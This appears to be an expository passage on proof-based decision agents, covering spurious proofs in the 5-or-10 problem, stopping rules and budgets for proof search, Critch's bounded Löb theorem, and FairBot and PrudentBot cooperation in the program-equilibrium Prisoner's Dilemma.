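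This choice of φ gives the agent the answer as an axiom, which makes the theorem look almost trivial. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that a consistency axiom is always enough. Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front, excludes all levels below n. The sentence φ has no variables, so it is always true from some level on, and PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ proves it for a large enough n. The designer therefore needs an n large enough for the problem, but doesn't need to know which outcome belongs to which action.

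Another version of the theorem compares the agent with a rival decision theory. On a fair problem, the best-first agent does at least as well as the rival if the agent's theory proves what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. Because the problem is fair, the agent can then prove that copying the rival's action would lead to the same outcome. Its search stops at that action or at one with an outcome at least as good.

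### Evil problems and predicted agents

No single n works for all fair problems. On the forum LessWrong, the user drnickbone showed that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein gave the argument a modal form. For a decision theory T, the problem is defined in terms of what T does in that same problem. Any agent that acts differently from T gets the best outcome, and any agent that acts the same gets the second-best. The fixed-point theorem ensures that such a problem exists. It is fair because T's action is fixed, and an agent's outcome depends only on whether its own action matches T's. T matches itself, so it gets the second-best outcome, while a simple program that takes another action gets the best one.

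If T is the best-first agent with PA and two actions, it takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1 and action 1 from level 2 on. The best outcome therefore goes to agents that take action 2. A best-first agent with PA + ¬□□⊥ can prove this, and takes action 2. But that agent is different from T and has its own evil problem, so the theorem and drnickbone's result are compatible.

Fallenstein distinguishes this kind of failure from the one in the 5-or-10 variant. If T had acted differently in its evil problem, the prediction would have changed to match, and T would still have got the second-best outcome. So T loses only in comparison with other programs. In the variant, the agent itself could have got 10 by acting differently, at least on the intuitive reading.

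The optimality theorem also fails when the environment predicts the agent by proof instead of running it. Suppose the outcome is good in one problem if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and good in another if PA proves that it takes action b. A program that always takes a gets the good outcome in the first problem, and one that always takes b gets it in the second, but no modal agent gets it in both. If □⊥ holds, every box in the agent's formula is true, so the agent takes the same action in both problems. PA can prove this implication. If PA also proved that the agent takes a in the first problem and b in the second, it would prove ¬□⊥, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not.

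The difficulty remains even if the agent's theory gets stronger as it goes along. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers an "escalating" modal agent that uses a stronger theory for each successive question, adding at each stage the axiom that the previous theory is consistent. A theory can fail to predict such an agent even if it has many of these axioms. In environments that use such a theory to predict the agent, the escalating agent can do worse than a program that always takes the same action.

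## When the search stops

An oracle returns an answer even when no proof exists, but an ordinary program has to search for a proof and at some point must stop and act. In the 5-or-10 problem, where U returns 5 if A takes a₅ and 10 if A takes a₁₀, the stopping rule can change A's action even if the theory, the targets and the search order stay the same.

Suppose A finds some valid proofs of sentences of the form A = a → U = u and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Call that action b and its payoff u*. PA is sound, so A = b → U = u* is true. A takes b, so it receives exactly u*. A spurious proof can therefore harm A only by making it stop before it finds a proof of a higher payoff.

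### Five stopping rules

| Stopping rule | Always halts? | What a hit establishes | What silence establishes | When the default action applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first payoff proof and take its action | No | A gets the payoff in that proof | Nothing, since the search is still running | Never |
| Stop when every action has one payoff proof, then take the best | No | A gets the highest payoff it stored, but those for other actions may be spurious | Nothing, since the search is still running | Never |
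| Check every string of at most N symbols, then take the best payoff | Yes | A gets the highest payoff provable within N | The target has no proof of at most N symbols | If no action has a payoff proof within N |
| Search without limit for all payoff proofs, then take the best | Never halts | A has a candidate payoff but never acts on it | Nothing, since the search is still running | Never |
| Search heuristically until time runs out, then take the best | Yes | A gets the highest payoff it found | None of the candidates A tried was a proof of the target | If A found no payoff proof in time |

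The first two rules do halt in 5-or-10, because both actions have short natural proofs. If A acts on the first payoff proof it finds, it takes a₅ whenever a proof about a₅ comes first. It then gets 5, as proved, so A can make this mistake without a spurious proof. If A instead waits for one proof per action, it can compare payoffs, but the payoff it stores for a₁₀ may be a spurious 0. Adding a budget makes both rules halt in every problem without changing what A does when it finds a proof.

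Checking every proof of up to N symbols before acting works better. If the natural proof of A = a₁₀ → U = 10 is within that limit, A finds it, along with any spurious proofs within the limit. The highest payoff A has found is then at least 10. Since A receives that payoff and U never exceeds 10, A must have taken a₁₀.

Without a limit, the same rule never produces an action. A may find proofs of 5 and 10 within a second, but it can never stop waiting for a proof of 1,000. If the designer knows that no payoff exceeds 10, A can stop as soon as it finds a proof of 10, but it may run forever if 10 is unavailable.

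*A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) compares stopping at the first proof with collecting them all. Here U is the number A outputs, 5 or 10. The agent looks for a function f from actions to payoffs such that PA proves U = f(A), and takes the action with the highest payoff under f. If it stops at the first such f, it might find the one with f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 0. The post argues that a proof of U = f(A) for this f would make the agent output 5, which would make U = f(A) true, so Löb's theorem supplies the proof. That argument skips a step, because the agent outputs 5 only if it finds this f before the natural one, f(x) = x.

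The second agent in the post collects every f for which PA proves U = f(A), and takes the action with the highest payoff under any of them. A false f could mislead it only by assigning a worse action a payoff at least as high as the true maximum, and the payoff the agent then received would contradict this. A commenter objected that it is unclear when the search should stop, and that if it covers all proofs up to some maximum length, "nobody knows if the problem comes back or not." But the post's argument needs only that the agent finds the true f, so it still works with a length limit if the proof of the true f fits within it. The post's author replied that the agent searches all proofs, so it is no longer an ordinary algorithm, although a halting oracle could run it when there are finitely many possible functions.

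It is less clear whether trying shorter proofs first protects an agent that stops at the first proof it finds. In the discussion of *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the reader orthonormal considered an agent that acts on the shortest proof that some action is best, and asked whether someone could write an environment that guarantees a spurious proof comes first. Slepnev did not know. Another reader, gRR, proposed environments that search for the spurious proof themselves and set the payoffs accordingly. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem applies only if PA can prove from the code that the agent acts on the spurious proof whenever one exists, and the agent might find a different proof earlier. A revised environment avoided this problem by fixing the payoffs as soon as its own search succeeded. But gRR withdrew it after noticing that its search would succeed whichever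 agent it faced, so the supposedly worse action was actually better.

### The length-limited agent of 2010

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes an agent that searches all proofs up to a maximum length before it acts. The world is a program U that calls the agent A and returns a payoff, and the agent has the source code of both. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form A = a → U = u, for different values of a and u. When the search ends, it takes the action with the highest payoff found.

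The agent always halts, because it reads the world's code and checks a finite number of strings without ever running the world. The two programs therefore don't call each other forever, which one reader had worried would happen, for instance in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents.

Another reader suggested the simpler method of replacing each call to the agent with a constant, running the world, and keeping the constant that gives the highest payoff. Slepnev agreed that his agent adds little to this in easy cases. His agent is useful when the world contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value as the agent, because proof search can discover that connection, while replacing only the explicit calls would miss it.

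Slepnev explains why the agent works with an argument close to the one at the start of this section. Most of the sentences the agent proves are about actions it won't take. The sentence that promises the highest payoff must still be correct, because the agent makes its first half true by taking that action. He adds that the agent cannot derive a contradiction from any of these hypothetical actions. If it could, it would also prove an arbitrarily high payoff for that action and take the action, which would show that PA is inconsistent.

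A reader expanded this into a proof that each action has only one provable payoff. In outline, with N as the limit:

1. Suppose A takes b, and PA proves two different payoffs for another action a.
2. Then A = a leads to a contradiction, so PA proves A = a → U = u for every u, including some u higher than any payoff found for b.
3. A would therefore have taken a instead of b.

Step 2 can fail because A checks only proofs of up to N symbols. The proof of the very high payoff contains both of the original proofs, so it may have nearly 2N symbols. The argument works if each original proof has at most about N/2 symbols. If they are longer, A may find proofs of two different payoffs for an action it doesn't choose, but it still receives the highest payoff it has found.

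### Whether the agent can foresee its choice

Another explanation of the agent's success is that it can't predict its own choice. If A could prove A ≠ a₁₀ during its search, it could prove any payoff for a₁₀. But since A halts, PA does prove which action it takes. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (March 2012), Vladimir Nesov concludes that we can at best hope the agent won't find such a proof before it decides. The most obvious proof traces A's whole run. That run checks every string of at most N symbols, so the trace is far longer than N and A cannot find it.

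However, a program can have a much shorter proof of its own output. *AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev wrote under the username Cousin it, gives a simple example. A program P checks all proofs up to a maximum length, looking for a proof that P itself returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0.

P returns 1, at least when its budget k is large enough. PA can prove from P's code that if "P returns 1" has a proof of at most k symbols, then P finds it and returns 1. This reasoning is the same for every k, so Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies, and PA proves that P returns 1 without tracing the search. Apart from a fixed part, that proof needs only about as many symbols as it takes to write k, so it is short enough for P to find.

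The length-limited agent can foresee its choice too, and this need not do any harm. Suppose that in 5-or-10 it considers only the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 and breaks ties in favour of a₁₀. PA can prove what it does as follows:

1. The natural proof of A = a₁₀ → U = 10 has at most N symbols, so A finds it.
2. A considers no payoff above 10, so nothing it finds for a₅ can beat this.
3. A takes a₁₀.

The length of this argument depends mainly on the natural proof in line 1, because PA only has to check that proof, not the rest of the search. If N is large enough, A also finds this argument, and with it proofs that a₅ pays 0 and that a₅ pays 10, but it still takes a₁₀.

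Suppose A also considers payoffs above 10. If A ≠ a₅ had a proof a little shorter than N symbols, A would also find a proof of A = a₅ → U = 11. A receives the highest payoff it has found, so it would have to receive at least 11, but U never pays that much. So every proof of A ≠ a₅ has at least about N symbols. In this version, A can't foresee its choice because of what it would do with such a proof. The same kind of self-reference keeps AntiBot from finding a proof of its own action.

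Readers of the 2010 post gave a different reason. They said that to prove it will take a₁₀, the agent would have to prove that it won't find a higher payoff for a₅, and this requires the consistency of PA. For a fixed N, though, PA only needs to rule out contradictory proofs up to about 2N symbols, and it can do so for any particular N. The difficulty for A is the length of the resulting proof.

### The magic constant

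In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the limit N a "magic constant" because nothing in U determines its value. The agent works only if N is at least the length of the natural proof, and nothing in its code ensures this.

Suppose N is 1,000,000 and A faces the version of 5-or-10 with a long computation in the branch for a₁₀. If every proof that a₁₀ yields 10 is longer than a million symbols, A finds a payoff of 5 for a₅ and none for a₁₀, so it takes a₅ even though no spurious proof has misled it. Increasing N enough solves this problem, but not others with still longer computations. No computable function bounds the length of the shortest proofs for arbitrary targets, so no general formula gives a sufficient N from the length of U's code.

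The right N also depends on how U is written. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed out that two programs may compute the same function but differ in what an agent can prove with limited resources. An agent with N = 1,000,000 could take a₁₀ with one version of U and a₅ with another.

Without a limit on the search, A needs another condition for stopping. It never acts if it waits for every possible payoff proof. If it stops after finding one for each action, it may find a spurious proof, which Slepnev called a "silly" counterfactual, before the natural one. Its decision then depends on the search order, a problem that using the whole budget avoided.

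Readers suggested recognising silly counterfactuals by their proofs, for example by having an agent reject "if P, then Q" when "not P" has a shorter proof. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Proving that an agent behaves well would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, and he knew of no formal way to discuss that.

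### The diagonal rule with a budget

With an oracle, the diagonal rule ensures that PA proves no false payoff for any action. An ordinary program can apply the rule to proofs up to some length M. Here is an agent that searches for payoffs up to length N:

1. For each action a, check every string of at most M symbols for a proof of A ≠ a. At the first hit, take a.
2. For each action, search for a payoff proof of at most N symbols, and store the first payoff found.
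3. Take the action with the highest stored payoff.

We must assume that PA is sound and that, for each action, the true payoff has a proof of at most N symbols. How large must M then be to ensure that A stores only true payoffs?

Suppose a₁₀ had two payoff proofs within the limit, one for the true 10 and one for a false 0:

1. ⊢_N A = a₁₀ → U = 10, by the assumption about true payoffs.
2. ⊢_N A = a₁₀ → U = 0, by supposition.
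3. U has only one output, so A = a₁₀ leads to a contradiction. Let c be the number of symbols needed to derive this from the two sentences.
4. ⊢_(2N+c) A ≠ a₁₀, by writing out both proofs and then the derivation in line 3.
5. If M is at least 2N + c, the diagonal check covers this proof. It therefore fires, on this proof or an earlier one, and A takes some action that PA proves it doesn't take.
6. This contradicts the soundness of PA, so there is no such false payoff proof.

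The same argument applies to a₅. A therefore stores 5 and 10, whichever payoff proofs it finds first, and takes a₁₀.

With N = 1,000,000 and c = 500, M must be at least 2,000,500. If M is also 1,000,000, the argument no longer works. Suppose the natural proof for a₁₀ has 900,000 symbols and a spurious proof that a₁₀ yields 0 has 600,000. Together they give a 1,500,500-symbol proof of A ≠ a₁₀, which is too long for the diagonal check to find. If A tries shorter proofs first, it then stores 0 for a₁₀ and takes a₅. This is consistent with the soundness of PA, because A ≠ a₁₀ is now true.

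Setting M equal to N still blocks some spurious proofs. If a spurious proof contains the line A ≠ a₁₀, the part up to that line is a proof of A ≠ a₁₀ with at most N symbols, so the diagonal check would find it. The spurious proof in the example must therefore reach its conclusion without that line. The argument about Fallenstein's variant of 5-or-10 did so by applying Löb's theorem to the payoff sentence itself.

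Even a diagonal check up to 2,000,500 symbols may not help if the true payoff has no proof within N. For example, a false payoff might have a proof of 600,000 symbols while the natural proof of the true payoff takes three million. Together they prove A ≠ a₁₀, but the combined proof is too long for the check to find. The rule therefore doesn't remove Slepnev's constant, because the designer still has to know that N is large enough for the natural proofs.

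Nesov presents the same idea with slightly different quantities. He starts from the length L of the natural proofs and lets the agent search in order of length, so it must decide within the N steps it takes to reach proofs of length L. Running the diagonal check for N steps keeps the agent from predicting its decision before making it. To exclude false payoffs as well, he extends the check to a larger number of steps M, enough to cover proofs a little longer than 2L. He says this gives the same guarantee as the oracle version, "albeit at the cost of having to know L."

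A reader called endoself objected that the number of steps is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could also increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it does not in his example. The designer needs an L that is still an upper bound after they choose M to fit it.

In 5-or-10, it is easy to make M large enough. The natural proofs use only U's test for each action, so M affects their length only if they have to write out A's code. Even then, increasing M from 1,000,000 to 2,000,500 adds only one binary digit each time the number appears. But a different U might rerun A's diagonal check and make the payoff depend on the result. A natural proof might then have to show that the check finds nothing, which could take around M symbols or many more. In that case, there may be no M that is large enough.

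An agent can also choose M after it has found some proofs. Suppose it searches without limit, in order of length, until it has one payoff proof for each action. If the longest has L symbols, it then runs the diagonal check up to M = 10ᴸ symbols. A false payoff proof of at most L symbols and a natural proof of n symbols together refute the action within L + n + c symbols. The check finds this refutation unless n is greater than about 10ᴸ, which is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for L = 1,000.

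This agent needs no fixed limit, but its designer still chose arbitrarily how fast the check grows. It can also run forever if some action has no provable payoff. If the natural proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one, the agent may still act on the spurious proof.

The diagonal rule takes far more computation than 5-or-10 requires. Without the rule, an agent that checks every string of up to 1,000,000 symbols and takes the action with the best payoff also gets 10. The rule extends the search to 2,000,500 symbols, which, with an alphabet of 50, multiplies the number of strings by a number with about 1.7 million digits. With the rule, however, A also finds the correct payoffs for the actions it doesn't take. Nesov thinks it may be useful more generally for an agent's action to be unpredictable within the limit while other programs can still prove what follows if it takes a given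 action.

### What the agent does when it finds nothing

If the search ends without the proofs the agent was looking for, its code still has to specify an action. When someone asked what the 2010 agent would do if it found no payoff proof at all, the answer in the discussion was that it could act at random or return zero. Slepnev's oracle agent fails when even one action lacks a provable payoff.

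The choice matters in the version of 5-or-10 with a long computation. Suppose A has found 5 for a₅ and nothing for a₁₀:

| Treatment of the missing payoff | A takes | Payoff if the long branch returns 10 | Payoff if it returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the action, or count its payoff as 0 | a₅ | 5 | 5 |
| Count its payoff as higher than any number | a₁₀ | 10 | 0 |
| Break down | Nothing | None | None |

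No treatment gives the best result in both columns, because the search ends the same way in both. The default action is a guess the designer makes before the search begins. If A ignores a₁₀, it still receives the highest payoff it has proved, a guarantee it loses if it takes a₁₀ on an optimistic guess.

The default can also change what is provable about the agent. A simpler version of P searches for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. If its default is also 1, PA can prove its output without Löb's theorem, because it returns 1 whether the search succeeds or fails. If the default is 0, the short proof needs Löb's theorem. If the program instead returns 0 after a success and 1 after a failure, it behaves like AntiBot. It returns 1, but the proof is too long for it to find.

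One proposal in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* was to use incomplete arguments instead of a default. The agent would prove sentences of the form "if X holds and A = a, then U = u", where X is an unproved assumption. It would then average the payoffs for each action, giving more weight to those with shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be a very short falsehood, which would imply every payoff for every action and make the average useless. Another reader suggested logics in which a falsehood does not imply everything, but nobody worked out an agent based on one.

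### Searching heuristically until time runs out

Listing every string is hopeless in practice. A reader noted that the 2010 agent could not run even on a toy problem like Newcomb's. A practical prover tries promising steps and skips most candidates, so it may find a proof a million symbols long and miss one that is only a thousand. Any proof it finds is as reliable as any other, because a machine can check it. But if it finds nothing, a short proof may still exist.

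If the time limit is a number of computational steps, A's output still follows from its code, and PA can prove statements about it. If the limit is a number of seconds, the output also depends on the machine. One copy of A might find the proof that a₁₀ pays 10, while a slower copy runs out of time and takes a₅. A sentence like A = a₁₀ describes the output of a program, so it no longer settles what both copies do.

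Heuristics also affect which proofs come first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* uses a search program, Q, deliberately designed to look only for a proof favouring the worse action. Nesov comments that the danger comes from this selectivity combined with the agent acting on whatever Q finds. An ordinary search would also accept the natural proof, but Q ignores it.

Q lists proofs exhaustively, so it takes exponential time. Slepnev asked whether a program could instead construct the self-referential proof directly and quickly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had tried and failed but thought it might still be possible. This matters because he also thought a realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, for instance from books on game theory, and a supplier who could construct the spurious proof directly would not need to search for it.

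A heuristic agent might estimate how likely each payoff sentence is instead of proving it. A reader of the 2010 post once hoped to test such estimates by their accuracy, penalising a method for giving false sentences high probabilities. He then gave a counterexample in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The method assigns 99 percent probability to A = 1 → U = 1 and to A = 2 → U = 5, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so the method passes the accuracy test.

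Requiring the sentences to be provable would not be enough either. If the agent and its estimates are deterministic, PA can prove each step of the run, and so prove that A ≠ 1. It therefore also proves A = 1 → U = 1, even though U's code returns 1,000 for action 1.

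## Two programs that search for proofs about each other

In the 5-or-10 problem, the environment only runs the agent and pays it. If the environment contains a second program that also acts on proofs, what one program finds can depend on what the other finds. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

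| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2, whatever the opponent does. If two players meet once and choose independently, each therefore does better by defecting, although both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

The choices are no longer independent if the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before it acts. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, but an extra comment in one copy makes both defect. A more flexible program might run its opponent to see what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that programs can cooperate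 by simulating each other if their design avoids this loop, and argued that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs.

FairBot avoids the loop by searching for a proof of its opponent's cooperation instead of running the opponent.

### Two FairBots without budgets

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a FairBot with no limit on its proof search. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. No ordinary program can follow this rule against every opponent, so the paper treats agents as formulas of arithmetic, much as provability logic treats Slepnev's oracle agent.

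Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Their definitions give □B → A and □A → B. The rest of the argument is short:

1. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from the two definitions.
2. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of a conjunction gives a proof of each half.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
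4. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Both FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The derivation doesn't require the two programs to be identical, so they can be written in different programming languages or encode formulas as numbers in different ways. They can even use theories that contradict each other. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + □⊥ cooperates with one that uses PA + ¬□⊥, because both theories include PA and the derivation needs only PA.

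The definitions alone also allow mutual defection, since two FairBots with no proof of each other's cooperation would both defect. Löb's theorem rules this out because each FairBot searches for a proof of cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program with the actions swapped, called CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The same derivation shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than FairBot.

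A player facing FairBot can't gain by submitting a different program. If that program defects, FairBot can't find a proof that it cooperates, because the proof system is sound, so both defect and the player gets 1. If it cooperates, the player gets at most 2. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 term for a pair of programs that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this equilibrium the same way, using Löb's theorem to show that the programs cooperate and checking separately that neither player gains by deviating.

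### The argument that each waits for the other

If each FairBot searches only proofs of at most k symbols, both searches end, so these are ordinary programs. The question is whether each one finds its proof within that limit.

Two FairBots might seem certain to defect against each other. The first cooperates only if it proves that the second does, and the second cooperates only if it proves that the first does. So the first seems to need a proof that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. If so, no such proof fits within k symbols. Since neither program has an instruction to cooperate first, both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

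Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the outcome wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty in total at several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 percent predicted defection.

The argument assumes that a proof of cooperation has to go through the other program's search layer by layer, but the four-line derivation above doesn't do that. Still, that derivation doesn't settle the bounded case, because Löb's theorem fails when provability is restricted to one fixed budget. Working up from smaller budgets doesn't help, since two FairBots with budget k never refer to a FairBot with budget k − 1.

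### The bounded Löb theorem

Critch's theorem avoids this failure by letting the budget vary. How fast the budget has to grow depends on how many symbols PA needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists. Let E be a computable function such that if φ has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then □_ℓφ has a proof of at most E(ℓ) symbols. PA must also be able to prove that E has this property.

Say that one function outgrows another if it eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the other. The theorem, which Critch presented in 2016 and published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, requires a computable function f that outgrows E(c · log k) for every constant c. If ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)) for such an f, then there is some number k̂ for which ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

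If E is linear, f only has to outgrow log k. If E is a polynomial of degree 16, as in the bound Duclaux and colleagues proved, f has to outgrow (log k)¹⁶. The function f(k) = k outgrows both. The version in Critch and colleagues requires only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of log k. Critch's 2016 proof requires the stronger condition, but the difference doesn't affect FairBot.

The proof uses two lengths, g(k) and h(k), between log k and f(k). The function g must outgrow log k, h must outgrow E(g(k)), and f must outgrow h. For example, if f(k) = k and E is linear, then g(k) = (log k)² and h(k) = (log k)³ work.

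1. **A self-referential formula.** A version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter gives a formula ψ(k) such that ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k))). The proof has some fixed number of symbols, whatever k is.
2. **The first substitution.** To obtain this equivalence for one particular k, PA repeats the general proof and substitutes the numeral for k. Beyond a fixed part, this costs about log k symbols.
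3. **A supposed proof.** Reasoning inside PA, suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Together with the equivalence, it gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) that is longer by only about log k symbols.
4. **The certificate.** The supposed proof also gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k), which has at most E(g(k)) symbols. For large k this is less than h(k).
5. **The total.** Stages 3 and 4 combine into a proof of p(k) with at most g(k) + h(k) symbols, plus a term of order log k. For large k the total is below f(k), so □_f(k) p(k).
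6. **The assumption.** The theorem assumes that □_f(k) p(k) implies p(k). So PA has proved, for all large k, that □_g(k) ψ(k) implies p(k). By stage 1 this implication is equivalent to ψ(k), so PA proves ψ(k) for all large k. That proof has a fixed number N of symbols.
7. **The second substitution.** To prove ψ(k) for a particular large k, PA again only has to substitute the numeral. Since g outgrows log k, the resulting proof has at most g(k) symbols once k is above some k̂. PA can prove this for all such k at once, which gives ⊢ ∀k > k̂, □_g(k) ψ(k).
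8. **The conclusion.** Stages 6 and 7 give ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

Stage 4 requires the most proof length, which is the reason for the condition on f. A fixed budget would fail at stage 7, as it does for AntiBot's sentence. Here a single proof of N symbols covers every large k, so its length stays the same as the budget g(k) grows.

Some made-up numbers show the effect. Critch shows that the proof's length after substitution is at most 2N + log k plus a constant. Let N be 10,000, ignore the constant, and take g(k) = (log k)². For k = 2¹⁰⁰, the proof of ψ(k) may have 20,100 symbols, but g(k) is only 10,000, so stage 7 doesn't work yet. For k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the proof has at most 21,000 symbols and g(k) is 1,000,000, so stage 7 works.

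A separate proof for each k would not be enough. Ruling out all strings of up to g(k) symbols one by one would take a proof exponentially longer than g(k), so stage 7 would fail for every k. The theorem's assumption must also be one general statement, because PA proves each instance of it even when p(k) is false.

### What the theorem says about FairBot

Let p(k) be the sentence that a FairBot with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then the search succeeds and FairBot cooperates. PA proves this from the code with one short argument for all k, so ⊢ ∀k (□ₖ p(k) → p(k)). By the theorem, PA proves p(k) for every k above some k̂.

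The argument so far shows that cooperation is provable, but not that the programs find a proof. Because PA is sound and proves that the two FairBots cooperate, they do cooperate. Each cooperates only if its search finds a proof of at most k symbols, so each program has found such a proof.

FairBot searches for a proof of only one statement and accepts any such proof, so the order in which it tries candidates can greatly affect its running time but not its result. Trying all strings takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but Critch and colleagues point out that both programs finish in a fraction of a second if the first string happens to be the proof of cooperation. They conjecture that two FairBots using a heuristic theorem prover could find the proof on an ordinary computer, and leave this as an open problem.

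Critch proves that the threshold k̂ in "for all sufficiently large k" exists but doesn't calculate it. It depends on the theory, the proof format, the length of certificates and FairBot's own code. As a rough estimate, if g(k) = (log k)² and the certificate length is exactly ℓ¹⁶, Stage 4 takes (log k)³² symbols. For all but the smallest k, this is more than k until k reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A smaller g would lower this figure, and the constants ignored here would raise it. The figure only describes where this argument starts to work. Actual certificates may be much shorter than the bound, and a different argument may give a shorter proof of cooperation.

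The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether two FairBots with a budget of a billion symbols cooperate. If the budget k is too small for any proof of the target, they defect. The theorem doesn't even rule out that they cooperate at one budget below k̂ and defect at the next, because each budget gives a different program and a different target.

Unequal budgets cause another problem. Suppose a FairBot with budget m faces one with budget n. The opponent's code contains the number n, which takes about log n symbols to write. If n is large enough, the sentence the first FairBot has to prove is too long to write within its budget.

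Critch solves this by letting the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. For a function G, he calls an agent with parameter m G-fair if PA proves that it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most m + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other whenever both their parameters exceed some threshold, which may differ from pair to pair. With a linear E, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is fast enough, and it adds 7,000,000 symbols to the budget when the opponent's code has 1,000. The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the sentence that the two agents cooperate for all parameters m and n above k, so one proof again covers every pair of budgets.

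### PrudentBot

Two FairBots cooperate because each can prove that a certain search succeeds. Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that a search fails, and such proofs may be much longer.

Barasz and colleagues wanted an agent that improves on FairBot by taking advantage of CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could have got 3. Their PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if two conditions hold:

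- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + ¬□⊥ proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both, and here the stronger theory is needed:

1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent.
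3. PA + ¬□⊥ excludes this, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA alone doesn't, because it never proves that an unbounded search fails.
4. PA can verify that the proof in line 3 exists, and hence that FairBot meets the second condition.
5. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates if FairBot provably cooperates with it. The reverse follows from FairBot's definition, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation as it did for two FairBots.

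The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot cooperates with itself. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, neither FairBot nor PrudentBot would meet the second condition, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

An agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. Suppose X decides by what PA proves about its opponent's action toward X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with X. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X, so X has the same information about both opponents and cooperates with CooperateBot too. PrudentBot avoids this by also considering what its opponent does to DefectBot.

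Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for programs with limited budgets, "with the right parameters". Critch confirmed this for FairBot. For PrudentBot, the difficulty is choosing the parameters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded PrudentBot that runs both its searches in the same theory, with the same budget k. For large k it defects against CooperateBot, as intended. It is not known whether it cooperates with FairBot or with a copy of itself. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove within k symbols that FairBot's search with budget k fails against DefectBot.

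The original design would probably still work with budgets. If the second search uses PA + ¬□⊥, it can prove in about log k symbols that FairBot's search fails, because the one added axiom rules out contradictions in PA of every length. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues study all search in one theory, so the only remedy for them is to give the second search a larger budget.

### CupodTrollBot

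The same difficulty appears in a simpler match. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, rather than comparing the code directly. It defects if it finds such a proof and otherwise cooperates.

When CupodTrollBot plays FairBot, the sentence it tries to prove is false, so its search fails at every budget and it cooperates. FairBot tries to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. This is true, but only because CupodTrollBot's search fails, and FairBot has to prove that failure with the same budget of k symbols. With FairBot's action listed first, the outcome is (C, C) if such a proof fits and (D, C) if it doesn't.

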